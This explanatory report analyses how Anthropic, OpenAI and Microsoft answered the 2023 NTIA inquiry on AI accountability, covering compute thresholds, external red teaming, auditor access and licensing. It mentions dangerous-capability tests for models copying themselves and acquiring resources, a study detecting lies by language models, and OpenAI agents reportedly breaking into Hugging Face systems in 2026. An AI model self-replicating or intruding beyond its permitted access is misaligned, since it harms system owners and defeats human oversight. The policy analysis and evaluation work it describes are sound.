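# Frontier AI developers' comments to the 2023 NTIA inquiry on AI accountability

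## What the Commerce Department asked in April 2023

On 11 April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the country should check that AI systems work as their makers claim and do no harm. It did so through a request for comment (RFC), a published list of questions that anyone may answer in writing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all replied that June. No federal law dealt specifically with AI systems at the time, so the companies were commenting on possible future rules. They described which kinds of testing, disclosure and government permission they would accept as law and which they wanted to keep voluntary.

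### NTIA and its powers

Most of NTIA's work has little to do with AI. In a briefing for Congress, *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Zhu (2022) sorts it into four areas: managing the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, distributing broadband grants, advising the President, and researching telecommunications. In the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, Congress made the agency the President's principal adviser on telecommunications policy. Congress also authorized it there to study and make recommendations on the convergence of computers and communications, which is the listed function closest to AI.

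Nothing on that list lets NTIA set rules for AI developers, inspect their models or fine them. The list is open-ended, so this is an inference, but it seems safe. Zhu contrasts NTIA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress directly authorized to make and enforce rules for communications companies. NTIA's authority to tell the Air Force which frequencies to use does not extend to telling OpenAI what to test. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*, the speech that launched the inquiry, Davidson (2023), as head of NTIA, described the agency's job as thinking about "what the law ought to say".

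The form of the inquiry fits that role. NTIA published its questions on 13 April among the notices in the Federal Register (2023), the government's daily journal, and promised only a report on AI accountability policy. It did not publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency may issue first when it plans a regulation. According to the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013), such a notice starts the formal process of notice and comment.

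A company could therefore ask for a strict law in its reply without risk that NTIA would impose one. But the law firm Wiley, in *NTIA Seeks Comment on AI Accountability* (2023), advised businesses to consider replying because the report could influence later policy and regulation. The replies were public, and NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 of them.

### Why the inquiry came when it did

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023, four weeks before the RFC's launch. JD Supra, a legal news site, described the RFC as a response to the sudden spread of programs like ChatGPT. The University Times' *White House official seeks input on AI system policies during Pitt visit* also linked the launch event to the excitement about these programs.

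The text of the RFC supports this only in part. It mentions ChatGPT once, as an example in question 5, and does not mention GPT-4. Most of the dated footnotes record web pages that NTIA's staff last visited in January or February 2023, so their research had evidently begun before GPT-4 was released. The concerns are mostly older ones about automated decisions. Davidson spoke of mortgage algorithms that rejected more applicants from communities of color, hiring software that violated disability law, and deepfakes.

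Lawmakers were also working on AI rules. The Federal Register text cites the European Union's draft AI Act, which would require checks before deployment on certain high-risk systems (those whose use can seriously affect people's safety or rights). It also cites a New York City law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and several bills in Congress. Davidson counted 130 AI bills that American legislators proposed or passed in 2021.

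When it announced the inquiry, NTIA referred to growing concern about risks that had not yet appeared but could come from "increasingly powerful systems". Still, the frontier developers, which build general-purpose models near the limit of current ability, were answering a questionnaire written largely with loan or hiring algorithms in mind.

NTIA's preferred comparison was with company accounts. Investors trust a financial statement partly because an auditor has checked it, and the agency hoped for something similar in AI. It was less consistent about whether this would require government policy. Davidson said that policy had been necessary in finance and "may be necessary for AI". NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the agency's web page for the inquiry, stated more firmly that AI accountability would need policy and governance to develop, as financial accountability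 had.

### The terms

NTIA noted that official and academic documents used "assessment" and "audit" in various ways without a standard definition, and in question 8 it asked for better definitions. The meanings below will help in reading the companies' answers.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AI assurance | Evidence for outsiders that an AI system is lawful, safe and does what its maker claims | The service records and inspection report that a used-car seller shows a buyer |
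| Assessment | Any structured examination of a system's performance or risks, by its developer or by others | A landlord's room-by-room check of a flat before a tenant moves in |
| Audit | An examination against stated criteria, normally by someone independent of the developer | An outside accountant's check of a charity's books against accounting rules |
| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised body that a system or company meets a standard | The organic label on a carton of milk |
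| Red teaming | Testing a system by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully; "external" when the testers do not work for the developer | A shopkeeper pays a stranger to try to steal from the shelves |
| Registration | A duty to tell the government about a model or training run, without needing its permission | Parents report a birth to the registry office |
| Licensing | A duty to obtain the government's permission before building or releasing a model | A radio station gets an FCC licence before it broadcasts |

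NTIA observed that "audit" often refers to an outside review at a single point in time, but the agency also allowed for internal audits, which the team that built the technology might carry out. A company that promises "regular audits" in its letter may therefore not be promising outside review.

A developer required to register can carry on once it files a form, while one required to get a license must stop until an official approves, and approval may be refused.

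The filings repeatedly mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also part of the Commerce Department and develops measurements and technical standards. In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which the Federal Register text describes as a voluntary process for managing a wide range of AI risks. NTIA borrowed NIST's definition of an AI system and its list of the qualities that make one trustworthy, including reliability, security, privacy and fairness. Because no law required organisations to follow the framework, a company that praised it in June 2023 was endorsing a voluntary practice, unless it also asked Congress to make the framework compulsory.

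### The 34 questions

NTIA gave the public 60 days to comment, until 12 June, and grouped its questions under six headings: objectives, existing models, the subjects of accountability, records and transparency, barriers, and policy.

NTIA first asked about the purpose of accountability practices. An audit can verify a company's claim, check compliance with a law, or measure a system against nonbinding goals, and NTIA asked in question 1 whether these differences should change how auditors work. In a sub-question, it asked whether accountability practices can have meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. A developer that answers "no" concedes most of the case for legislation. In question 2, NTIA asked whether audits and certificates are mainly useful for winning outsiders' trust or for changing what a company does internally.

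Question 5 was about general-purpose models. NTIA expected other firms to build tools such as ChatGPT into their products, and it asked how accountability mechanisms could then help inform people about how the tools operate and whether they meet standards. This is difficult because a developer may not foresee how a customer will use its model, or know how the customer collected the data it supplied for training. In Question 15, NTIA asked where accountability efforts should focus along the chain from developer to customer. The answer has commercial consequences, since a developer may avoid a duty that is placed instead on a customer, such as a bank, that uses its model.

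NTIA next asked, in question 16, at which stage of a system's life audits should happen and how often. It described that life as running from early design through development and training to deployment. Auditors who examine a system before release can still stop a dangerous product but have to guess how people will use it, while those who examine it after release can study real use, though the system may already have caused harm.

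In question 17 NTIA asked how measures should vary with the risk of the technology or its setting, and who should calculate that risk. It described the measures as "whether voluntary or mandatory", which left open the choice between law and self-regulation. In question 18 it asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should be released with a quality assurance certificate. Davidson had been less neutral in his speech, where he asked what kinds of certification AI systems need before deployment, as if it were settled that they need some.

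Auditors also need records and access. In question 20, NTIA asked which logs, model versions and notes on the choice of data developers and users should keep, and for how long. In question 21, it asked what blocks the flow of information to outside examiners and which policies might ease access for researchers. The agency distinguished two kinds of independent audit here, and a company that welcomes "independent audits" could mean either. In a "black box" audit, the examiners work without the company's help and see only what the system does. In a "white box" audit, the company cooperates and gives them substantial access to the model and to its own processes.

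Questions 24 to 29 dealt with barriers to accountability. NTIA asked whether these included the lack of a federal privacy law or a federal AI law, nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets. It also asked what audits cost and who should pay. In its background text, NTIA had already named auditors' lack of access to systems, a shortage of qualified people and inadequate standards as obstacles, and warned that an audit with too narrow a scope could create a "false sense" of assurance. The last question, on the lack of measurable standards, is important for interpreting the replies because a company can support compulsory audits in principle but add that they must wait for good standards, which may take years.

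The final five questions were about government. NTIA asked what role public policy should have, "if any", and whether regulation should be sectoral (each existing regulator handles AI in its own field, such as banking or medicine) or horizontal (one set of rules covers every field). It asked what a federal AI law should contain, if one was desirable, and which agency should enforce it. It also asked about funding and incentives, and whether requirements should be uniform across the United States and abroad.

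None of the 34 questions mentions red teaming, registration or licensing. NTIA invited commenters to raise relevant matters it had left out, and the question about the contents of a federal law was a natural place to do so. A developer that proposed a licence was therefore raising the idea without being asked about it specifically. The idea was not new by June, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed it to a Senate subcommittee in May.

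### How strongly a company asks

Companies seldom plainly accept or reject a duty in their letters to agencies, and readers can easily see more commitment in the letters than they contain. The companies' positions can be sorted into five steps. The example sentences below are invented, and all concern external red teaming before release.

1. A legal duty now: "Congress must require external red teaming before any developer releases a frontier model."
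2. A legal duty once a condition is met: "Once NIST has published a testing standard, the law must require external red teaming."
3. A duty the government could consider: "Congress could consider a requirement for external red teaming."
4. A voluntary practice: "Developers should invite external red teams before release."
5. A duty the company opposes: "Congress should not require external red teaming, which would delay useful products."

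"Must" is the clearest of the three verbs, but in the second sentence the duty starts only if NIST publishes a standard, which may never happen. It therefore matters who controls that condition and whether anyone has a deadline for meeting it.

In a filing, "should" can request a law or give advice, depending on its subject, and both uses can sound equally firm in the same paragraph. "Congress should require red teaming" requests a law, so it belongs on the first step. "Developers should invite red teams" is advice that developers can ignore without penalty.

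A company that writes "could" commits itself to almost nothing. A company that wrote the third sentence in 2023 might support a red-teaming bill the next year or lobby against it without contradicting its letter.

A company that writes "we already red-team our models" is describing a voluntary practice, because it has not asked the government to compel anyone to do so. A company's silence about a duty does not count as opposition to it, because NTIA told commenters that they did not have to answer every question.

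## Anthropic: outside red teaming as a condition of release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, answered eleven of NTIA's 34 questions individually and covered three more in an opening summary. Its 21-page *AI Accountability Policy Comment* is almost entirely about highly capable general-purpose models and hardly mentions the loan and hiring algorithms behind many of NTIA's questions. Anthropic mainly asked for a rule barring developers from releasing an advanced model until outsiders had tried to make it fail. It named NIST as a possible host for these tests but did not say which agency would enforce this rule or any of its other proposals.

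### The duties, from firm to tentative

The table places each duty on the five-step scale, where 1 is a legal duty now and 5 is a duty the company opposes.

| Duty | What Anthropic attached to it | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose evaluation methods and results | Near term; not public where that would expose trade secrets | 1 |
| Register large training runs before they start | Confidential; the recipient and exact cutoff still open | 1 |
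| Follow secure software standards for frontier systems | No condition | 1 |
| Submit to external red teaming before release | Good outside testers must exist first | 2 |
| Test every model against a risk threshold | Research must first establish the threshold | 2 |
| Comply with government evaluation standards | Long term; NIST or a similar agency must write them | 2 |
| Accept chip tracking, on-site monitoring and penalties | The government "could also explore" these | 3 |
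| Face liability for failing to test and disclose risks | Could help if "carefully tailored" | 3 |
| Report serious safety incidents | Industry and government should design a framework | 3 |
| Publish model cards (short documents on a model's uses, limits and test results) | Anthropic promises its own and asks for common guidelines | 4 |
| Build only interpretable models | Infeasible now; perhaps later for the most capable models | 5 for now |

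Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would have to meet "some disclosure requirements" but could keep their filings from the public to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Anthropic hoped the disclosures would show researchers and policymakers where existing tests fall short, but confidential filings held by the government would show this only to policymakers.

Anthropic's proposed red-teaming mandate is weaker than it looks. Anthropic asked for the mandate in one bullet point, and in the next it asked the government to make sure that good outside testers existed before the mandate took effect. Its reason was that nearly everyone with the skill worked for a private AI lab. That was a fair concern in 2023, but Anthropic set no date and did not define "high-quality" testing, so the mandate could be delayed for years while the labs kept hiring the people needed as outside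 testers.

Anthropic told NTIA to "require" pre-registration of large training runs, but the corresponding heading in its blog post from the same week, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, used "establish" instead. The detailed proposals under the two headings barely differ, so Anthropic had probably not changed its mind, but someone who read only the post could think the proposed registry was voluntary.

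Anthropic's comment gave much less space to secure software and attached no condition to it. Anthropic wanted the government to require two existing sets of practices. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers how programmers should write and check code, and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts is a scheme for proving where each piece of a program came from. Among other things, these would require developers to assess threats, control access and document every change. Anthropic also advised labs to let nobody touch a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model) without a second person's approval.

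Anthropic opposed only one duty, a requirement that models be interpretable, meaning that people can work out from a network's internal numbers how it reaches its answers. It argued that no developer could comply and that nobody yet knew how to measure interpretability. It asked instead for research grants to universities, nonprofits and companies. Anthropic described itself as a leader in this research, so it stood to receive some of the grants, but its technical objection holds regardless.

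### An invented model under the proposed rules

Suppose a company plans to train a language model on 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic suggested 10^26 FLOP as the cutoff for registration, so the company would have to register.

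Before the chips start, it sends an office of its national government the following:

- the model's size and type
- the total computing power
- the date it expects to finish
- a safety plan and risk assessment
- its procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
- the team members responsible

The law would require the office to keep the file secret and to protect the full registry from theft and espionage. Larkfield can begin once it has filed.

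Reviews then take place during training, immediately after it, and before deployment. Testers examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, for specific abilities. Anthropic's examples were a model uploading itself to the internet and earning money there, designing weapons, launching cyberattacks, and changing the beliefs of a varied group of people on a given topic.

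Outsiders then red-team Heron. NIST might run the exercise centrally, or independent researchers might do it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic did not say how long the testers would have or what Larkfield would have to do about the faults they found.

Finally, someone compares Heron's results with a risk threshold, a level of dangerous ability that research would have to establish beforehand. If Heron falls below the threshold, Larkfield confirms that it has met the existing safety standards and releases the model. If Heron is above the threshold and its safeguards are too weak, Larkfield halts deployment and notifies regulators, who review the case at once. Heron then stays off the market until someone determines what safeguards it needs. Anthropic did not say what happens to a model above the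 threshold with adequate safeguards, but presumably the developer may release it.

If Larkfield removes a classifier (a filter that screens requests or answers) after release and Heron then scores very differently on a capability test, the model may need a new audit even though nobody has retrained it.

The largest gap is that Anthropic did not say who decides that a model's safeguards are insufficient. If Larkfield decides, the threshold is in effect a company policy with a duty to report, similar to the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted that September. If a regulator decides, Larkfield needs official consent to sell a model above the threshold, which amounts to a licence. Anthropic never asked for a licensing requirement for building or releasing models, but its halt rule could still create one for the most dangerous models.

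### The 10^26 line

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. GPT-4 used about a fifth of the amount that would have triggered registration, and Grok-3 used 4.6 times that amount. Epoch labels the GPT-4 figure low-precision and the Grok-3 figure high-precision, but the GPT-4 estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly five for the model to reach the threshold.

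Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's proposal would have covered its own Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimates the model's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls the estimate speculative and thinks the true figure probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Anthropic could settle the question because a developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, which is a decent argument for making developers report their compute.

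The proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP was well above any model publicly known in June 2023, including Anthropic's own. Epoch AI later counted models by size and found none above the threshold before Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, twenty months after Anthropic's comment. Developers would have had to register before training, somewhat earlier than release. The rule would have covered more companies over time. Epoch projected about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure four months after the comment, and some later laws also set thresholds by computing power.

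Anthropic's use of a computing threshold is in tension with its reply to question 17, on how to scale duties to risk. There it argued against thresholds based on size or computing power, because they go out of date quickly and rules that depend mainly on them will catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones. It said regulators should test what a model can do. Yet in replies to two other questions it offered 10^26 FLOP as grounds for an audit and as the threshold for registration. It defended the figure as a "rough proxy" to use until better capability tests exist.

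That defence works for the timing of audits, where a jump in a model's score can replace the compute figure as the trigger for a review once a good test exists. It does not work for registration, because Larkfield has to register Heron before training, when there is no model to test, and better evaluations would not change this. A registry of future training runs needs a measure that companies know in advance, and compute is the obvious one, so part of Anthropic's stopgap would be permanent. Anthropic's position would be coherent if it had said, as it nearly did, that compute should be used to decide who must report and capability to decide what happens to the model afterwards.

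In the meantime, a developer with a more efficient training method could still train a smaller model with dangerous abilities, using say 5 × 10^25 FLOP, without registering or triggering an audit. The risk threshold would cover this model, because Anthropic wanted models of any size tested against it, but the threshold did not exist. Compulsory red teaming might also cover it, depending on what counts as an "advanced" system, a term Anthropic left undefined.

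### How good the tests were

Anthropic acknowledged that the tests were not ready, calling the evaluations of 2023 "an incomplete patchwork." It warned that people outside the labs overestimated them. It sorted the evaluations into four types.

Multiple-choice tests are the simplest evaluations. One widely used example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has questions on subjects from mathematics to law. People do not normally give chatbots multiple-choice questions, so the scores may be a poor measure of real use. The tests can also take a lot of work to make. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures social bias across nine attributes such as race, gender identity and religion. According to Anthropic, seven doctoral students and a professor spent roughly 2.5 person-years on it over six months. There was no working public version, so each developer had to program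 the test from scratch.

Four months later, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gave more detail. Building BBQ had taken about two person-years, and one of Anthropic's best engineers had needed an uninterrupted week to get the test running. Some of the company's models then scored zero, which means no bias. The staff were pleased until one of BBQ's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not. On MMLU, Anthropic found that a change as small as putting the answer letters in square brackets could shift accuracy by about 5%.

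In the second type, an independent organisation runs the tests. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) gives many models the same tasks so that people can compare them. Models respond best to different styles of request, so a uniform style can make one look worse than it is. Anthropic complained that HELM misrepresented Claude for this reason. Anthropic also included the dangerous-capability work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in this category and said that work was at an early stage.

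The third type relies on human judges. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of models and say which was more helpful or harmless, though it admitted that these might not be the best qualities to test for. This type also includes red teaming. Anthropic said that a model may still have a weakness even if red teamers fail to get dangerous information out of it.

Models can also write or score tests. This is fast, but someone has to check the results. Anthropic reported that people agreed 90 to 100% of the time that model-written questions tested what they were meant to test. It was less satisfied with an automated measure of toxic language, because the scoring program often raised false alarms and flagged African American Vernacular English as toxic.

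Anthropic's concession about red teaming weakens its main proposal. Red teamers can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, so a developer may satisfy the release condition merely because the attackers ran out of time or ideas. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic proposed no minimum period, so its red-teaming mandate could become a formality.

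Anthropic wanted testing to be compulsory, but it also told policymakers not to write "static standards". It wrote that, at least in the near term, they should regard capabilities elicitation (getting a model to show abilities it has but does not readily display) as joint research between auditors and labs "rather than a compliance exercise".

These demands are compatible up to a point. A legislature can require a developer to admit outside testers for twenty working days and let them choose the tests. The risk threshold requires repeatable results as well, because no regulator can fairly stop the release of Heron over a test result unless a second team, testing the same model, would get roughly the same one. Testing then becomes a compliance exercise, with a pass mark that lawyers will argue about. Anthropic proposed joint research now and government standards in the long term, but it gave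 no date for the change and no way to tell when the research had matured enough.

The later record suggests that could take a long time. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), researchers judged that red teaming and case-by-case audits still fell "woefully short" of allowing systematic assessment. AI companies and outside evaluators said much the same in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), more than three years after Anthropic wrote. One of them, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, said it was very hard to make results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A developer that supported Anthropic's sequence in 2023 could therefore still sincerely say in 2026 that it was too early for binding standards. A modest duty with a fixed starting date would have been more useful than a strict one that depended on an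 open-ended condition.

### What an auditor needs to see

The comment is most detailed on auditors' access to models. Anthropic wrote that an auditor who runs an evaluation only once, or who uses the same API as an ordinary customer, will learn too little about a highly capable model. Models can often do new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Suppose Heron gives clumsy answers about breaking into computer networks. After fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples, it might do the job well, but an auditor who can only ask it questions would report a low risk. By fine-tuning the model, an auditor can also see what a criminal could do by customising it.

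*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares auditors' levels of access to an AI model with ways of inspecting a car. Black-box access is like being able to crash-test the car, and access to the weights is like being able to examine every component as well. Fine-tuning access falls somewhere between the two.

Anthropic did not want to give auditors its models' weights, though having them would let auditors fine-tune the models freely. The weights may represent tens of millions of dollars or more in computing costs, and malicious actors could misuse a stolen copy. The company wrote that it could not keep them secure if outside firms used them regularly. As a compromise, it was building a fine-tuning API for ARC. With such an API, the auditor submits training examples, the company's computers adjust the model, and the auditor tests the result without access to the weights.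 This would have been a gain, since ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested that model for OpenAI. Anthropic conceded that future audits, especially of interpretability, might need the weights themselves.

Later work, including *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), mostly supports deeper access. Charnock and colleagues agreed that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. They also noted that even if an auditor cannot see the model's weights, his training examples and any methods he finds for getting past safeguards would help an attacker if they leaked.

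More access is not always the best way to improve an audit, however. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the program used to analyse the answers. For measuring unequal treatment of two groups, tested across 1,650 small models, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit. The study did not test fine-tuning or dangerous capabilities, so it does not contradict Anthropic. It suggests that a law should match the access to the purpose of the audit, and that a bias audit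 may need much less access than a search for hidden abilities.

Anthropic's comment was not quite consistent on this point. Its decentralised version of compulsory red teaming would run through "researcher API access", but elsewhere the comment called audits through an ordinary customer's API insufficient. Unless researcher access included fine-tuning, a developer could satisfy the mandate with the kind of test that Anthropic thought too weak. Such tests remained common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders often had only black-box access through an API, and that even this depended on the developer's discretion.

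A company that promises "grey-box" access, the middle level, also leaves unclear whether auditors can fine-tune the model on their own data. Charnock and colleagues count such fine-tuning as grey-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it in a separate category with documents and source code.

### Auditors who need the company's staff

Anthropic had worked with ARC since November 2022 to test whether its language model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's evaluation project, then called ARC Evals, later became the independent nonprofit METR. According to METR's old home page, Beth Barnes led its small team of employees and contractors. The project also had a partnership with OpenAI and intended its tests to give early warning of dangerous models.

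Anthropic said in its comment that helping auditors took a lot of its resources, because they still relied heavily on people at the labs, who knew best how to get a model to perform. The comment did not report ARC's findings. In October 2023 Anthropic added that it had expected the collaboration to be straightforward but had ended up providing full-time help, which took resources away from its own internal testing. Anthropic also noted that auditors usually tell a company little about their methods, to protect the integrity of the test. After reading ARC's final report, it realised that with more detail it could have helped ARC find more of the behaviour ARC was looking for.

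ARC needed Anthropic's expertise to test the model well, but a less scrupulous company in Anthropic's place could use its knowledge of the test to steer the result. Anthropic acknowledged this conflict of interest. It said auditors should eventually be able to run independent evaluations that others can replicate. Until then, it said, companies and auditors should exchange staff through secondments, in which an employee of one organisation works temporarily at the other.

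Anthropic's argument for secondments is circular. It introduced them as a way to deal with conflicts of interest, then, when recommending them, added that "conflicts of interest would need to be addressed", without saying how. An auditor who spends six months at a lab learns how its models work, but also makes friends there and may hope for a job. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists later employment at the audited company, equity, and reliance on one client's contracts among the threats to an assessor's independence, and notes that such incentives bias findings in management's favour in financial auditing.

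Anthropic also did not include independence in its list of what third-party auditors need. In its summary, it asked for auditors who are technically literate, security-conscious and "flexible", meaning able to do light but robust checks without harming American competitiveness. Elsewhere it suggested "clean room" audits, in which the auditors have no direct contact with the system's developers and publish only high-level findings. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors who still need the developers' help to get a model to perform could not do such an audit properly.

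In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", similar to the secondments in its 2023 comment. Unlike in 2023, it required independence and ruled out evaluators who hold equity in the company. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, six METR employees would see almost everything except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies do give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its research.

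Access improved a great deal, and the dispute moved to publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

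A month later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study was separate from the embedded scheme but had the same weakness. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but defended them on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

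Secondments and employee-like access therefore greatly reduce the shortage of skill and information that Anthropic described. They do not make auditors independent, because the company can still decide whom to invite and what to redact. This affected METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. They stood by their findings but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment in drafting and redacting the report.

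The best argument for Anthropic's 2023 proposal is that a legal mandate would remove much of that pressure. A developer that must admit outside testers before every release cannot respond to a harsh report by inviting no testers next time. It could still pick gentler testers, unless a public body such as NIST chose them or did the testing itself. Anthropic offered central testing by NIST as one of two options and did not say which it preferred.

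## OpenAI and Microsoft: licences for the most capable models

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI proposed to NTIA that developers should need a licence before building the most capable models. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and built its supercomputer, had endorsed licences in May and sketched how they might work. OpenAI backed the principle but hedged nearly every duty that would come with a licence. Microsoft was firmer, but it had not worked out which models would need a licence or what tests they would have to pass.

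### What OpenAI already did

OpenAI did not go through NTIA's questions one by one. In the first half of its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), the company mostly describes its own practices and does not ask Congress to impose them on anyone.

OpenAI published "system cards" for new systems, describing how each system behaves, what risks it carries and what the company has done about them. It had published two so far, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI preferred to describe the whole system and not just the model, because the harm a model does also depends on who may use it, for what purpose, and whether anyone watches for abuse. It thought outsiders could reasonably expect this information, but providing it was still voluntary, which is step 4 on the five-step scale.

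OpenAI also red-teamed its systems, using both its own staff and outsiders who got early access. It chose the outsiders, who tended to be academics and people from industry, for their research or work experience in the area under test. OpenAI then checked their results and made changes "where appropriate". Because the company made these decisions itself, a tester who thought a model too dangerous to release could only try to persuade it. Anthropic's proposed red-teaming mandate had large gaps, but it would have made outside testing a legal condition of release.

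Alongside the red teams, OpenAI ran automated evaluations for content such as erotic, hateful and self-harm material, to compare versions of a model and help choose which to deploy. These tests measure how readily a model writes harmful text. They would not show whether it could help someone break into a power company's network, which is closer to the danger OpenAI gave as its reason for licences. OpenAI wrote that it was still "exploring and building" evaluations for dangerous capabilities, some automated and some run by human experts.

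OpenAI's usage policies, which it wrote and could change at any time, prohibited certain uses of its models. OpenAI trained the models to refuse some requests, and it used reviewers and software to catch people who broke the rules. A repeat offender could get a warning, a suspension or a ban.

The company thought voluntary commitments could cover pre-release testing, content provenance (records of where a picture or text came from), and trust and safety, even before new laws took full effect. It expected some of the eventual rules to apply across sectors and others to be specific to fields such as medicine, education and employment.

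### What OpenAI would let the government require

The passage on licences comes at the very end, and its verbs get weaker as it goes on. OpenAI began by endorsing work on registration and licensing rules for "future generations" of the strongest models. That phrase leaves out GPT-4, so OpenAI did not yet need the kind of licence it was endorsing. It added that such models may turn out to be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and that if they do, the requirements should match the danger. This condition puts the principle of licensing on step 2, a legal duty once a condition is met.

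The specific duties all appear in step 3, as options for the government to consider. OpenAI wrote that it "could be appropriate to consider" disclosure and registration "expectations" for training runs likely to produce such models. Anthropic had told NTIA to require registration, and had proposed a cutoff and a list of what to file. OpenAI proposed neither a cutoff nor a list, and insisted only that the information be kept secure.

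OpenAI wrote that developers "could be required" to obtain a licence, and that licensees could then have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. Companies that supply computing power could need licences too, which OpenAI called a potentially powerful tool for enforcement. It did not explain why, but the reason is presumably that a regulator can monitor a few large datacentres more easily than every group of programmers.

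OpenAI described the models that would need a licence as those likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe", which is the closest it came to a definition. It said the scale of its computing resources was a promising basis for extra duties on firms like itself, but did not elaborate or give a threshold in FLOP.

That phrase would set a moving threshold, unlike Anthropic's fixed cutoff of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose developers have shown that a model scoring 70 on some agreed test of ability is safe. A company aiming for 60 would need no licence, but one aiming for 80 would. If the second company succeeds and shows that its model is also safe, the threshold rises to 80. A fixed computing threshold covers more and more developers as chips get cheaper, but this one would rise with the most capable models and continue to cover only the leading developers.

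The idea is attractive, but nobody could have applied it in 2023. There was no agreed test, and OpenAI did not say who would decide that a model had been shown to be safe. A developer would also have to predict its model's score before training. Even if one model that scores 70 is safe, another with the same score may not be, because its developer may have left out the safeguards.

OpenAI was most cautious about outside assessors. It wrote that independent assessments, including those by third parties, "may be increasingly valuable", but listed several open questions: how to select assessors with the right expertise and incentives, what to assess a company or model against, and how to allow for systems that change over time. Anthropic had raised some of the same questions but still asked for a mandate, whereas OpenAI was "monitoring and considering" its own approach.

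OpenAI did not name outside testing as a condition of the licence, although it said that many of the practices NTIA was studying might be suitable conditions. A developer could therefore hold a licence under OpenAI's outline without any independent testing. Anthropic's proposal would require outside testing but, at least for models below the danger threshold, no government permission.

### What Altman had told the Senate

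Sam Altman had been bolder at a U.S. Senate hearing 27 days earlier, on 16 May 2023, though he started cautiously. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he said in his opening statement that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities.

Altman went further under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman said they should, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He was enthusiastic about a new agency to oversee the work, and when Graham suggested that it should be able to revoke licences, Altman said this should "clearly" be among its powers.

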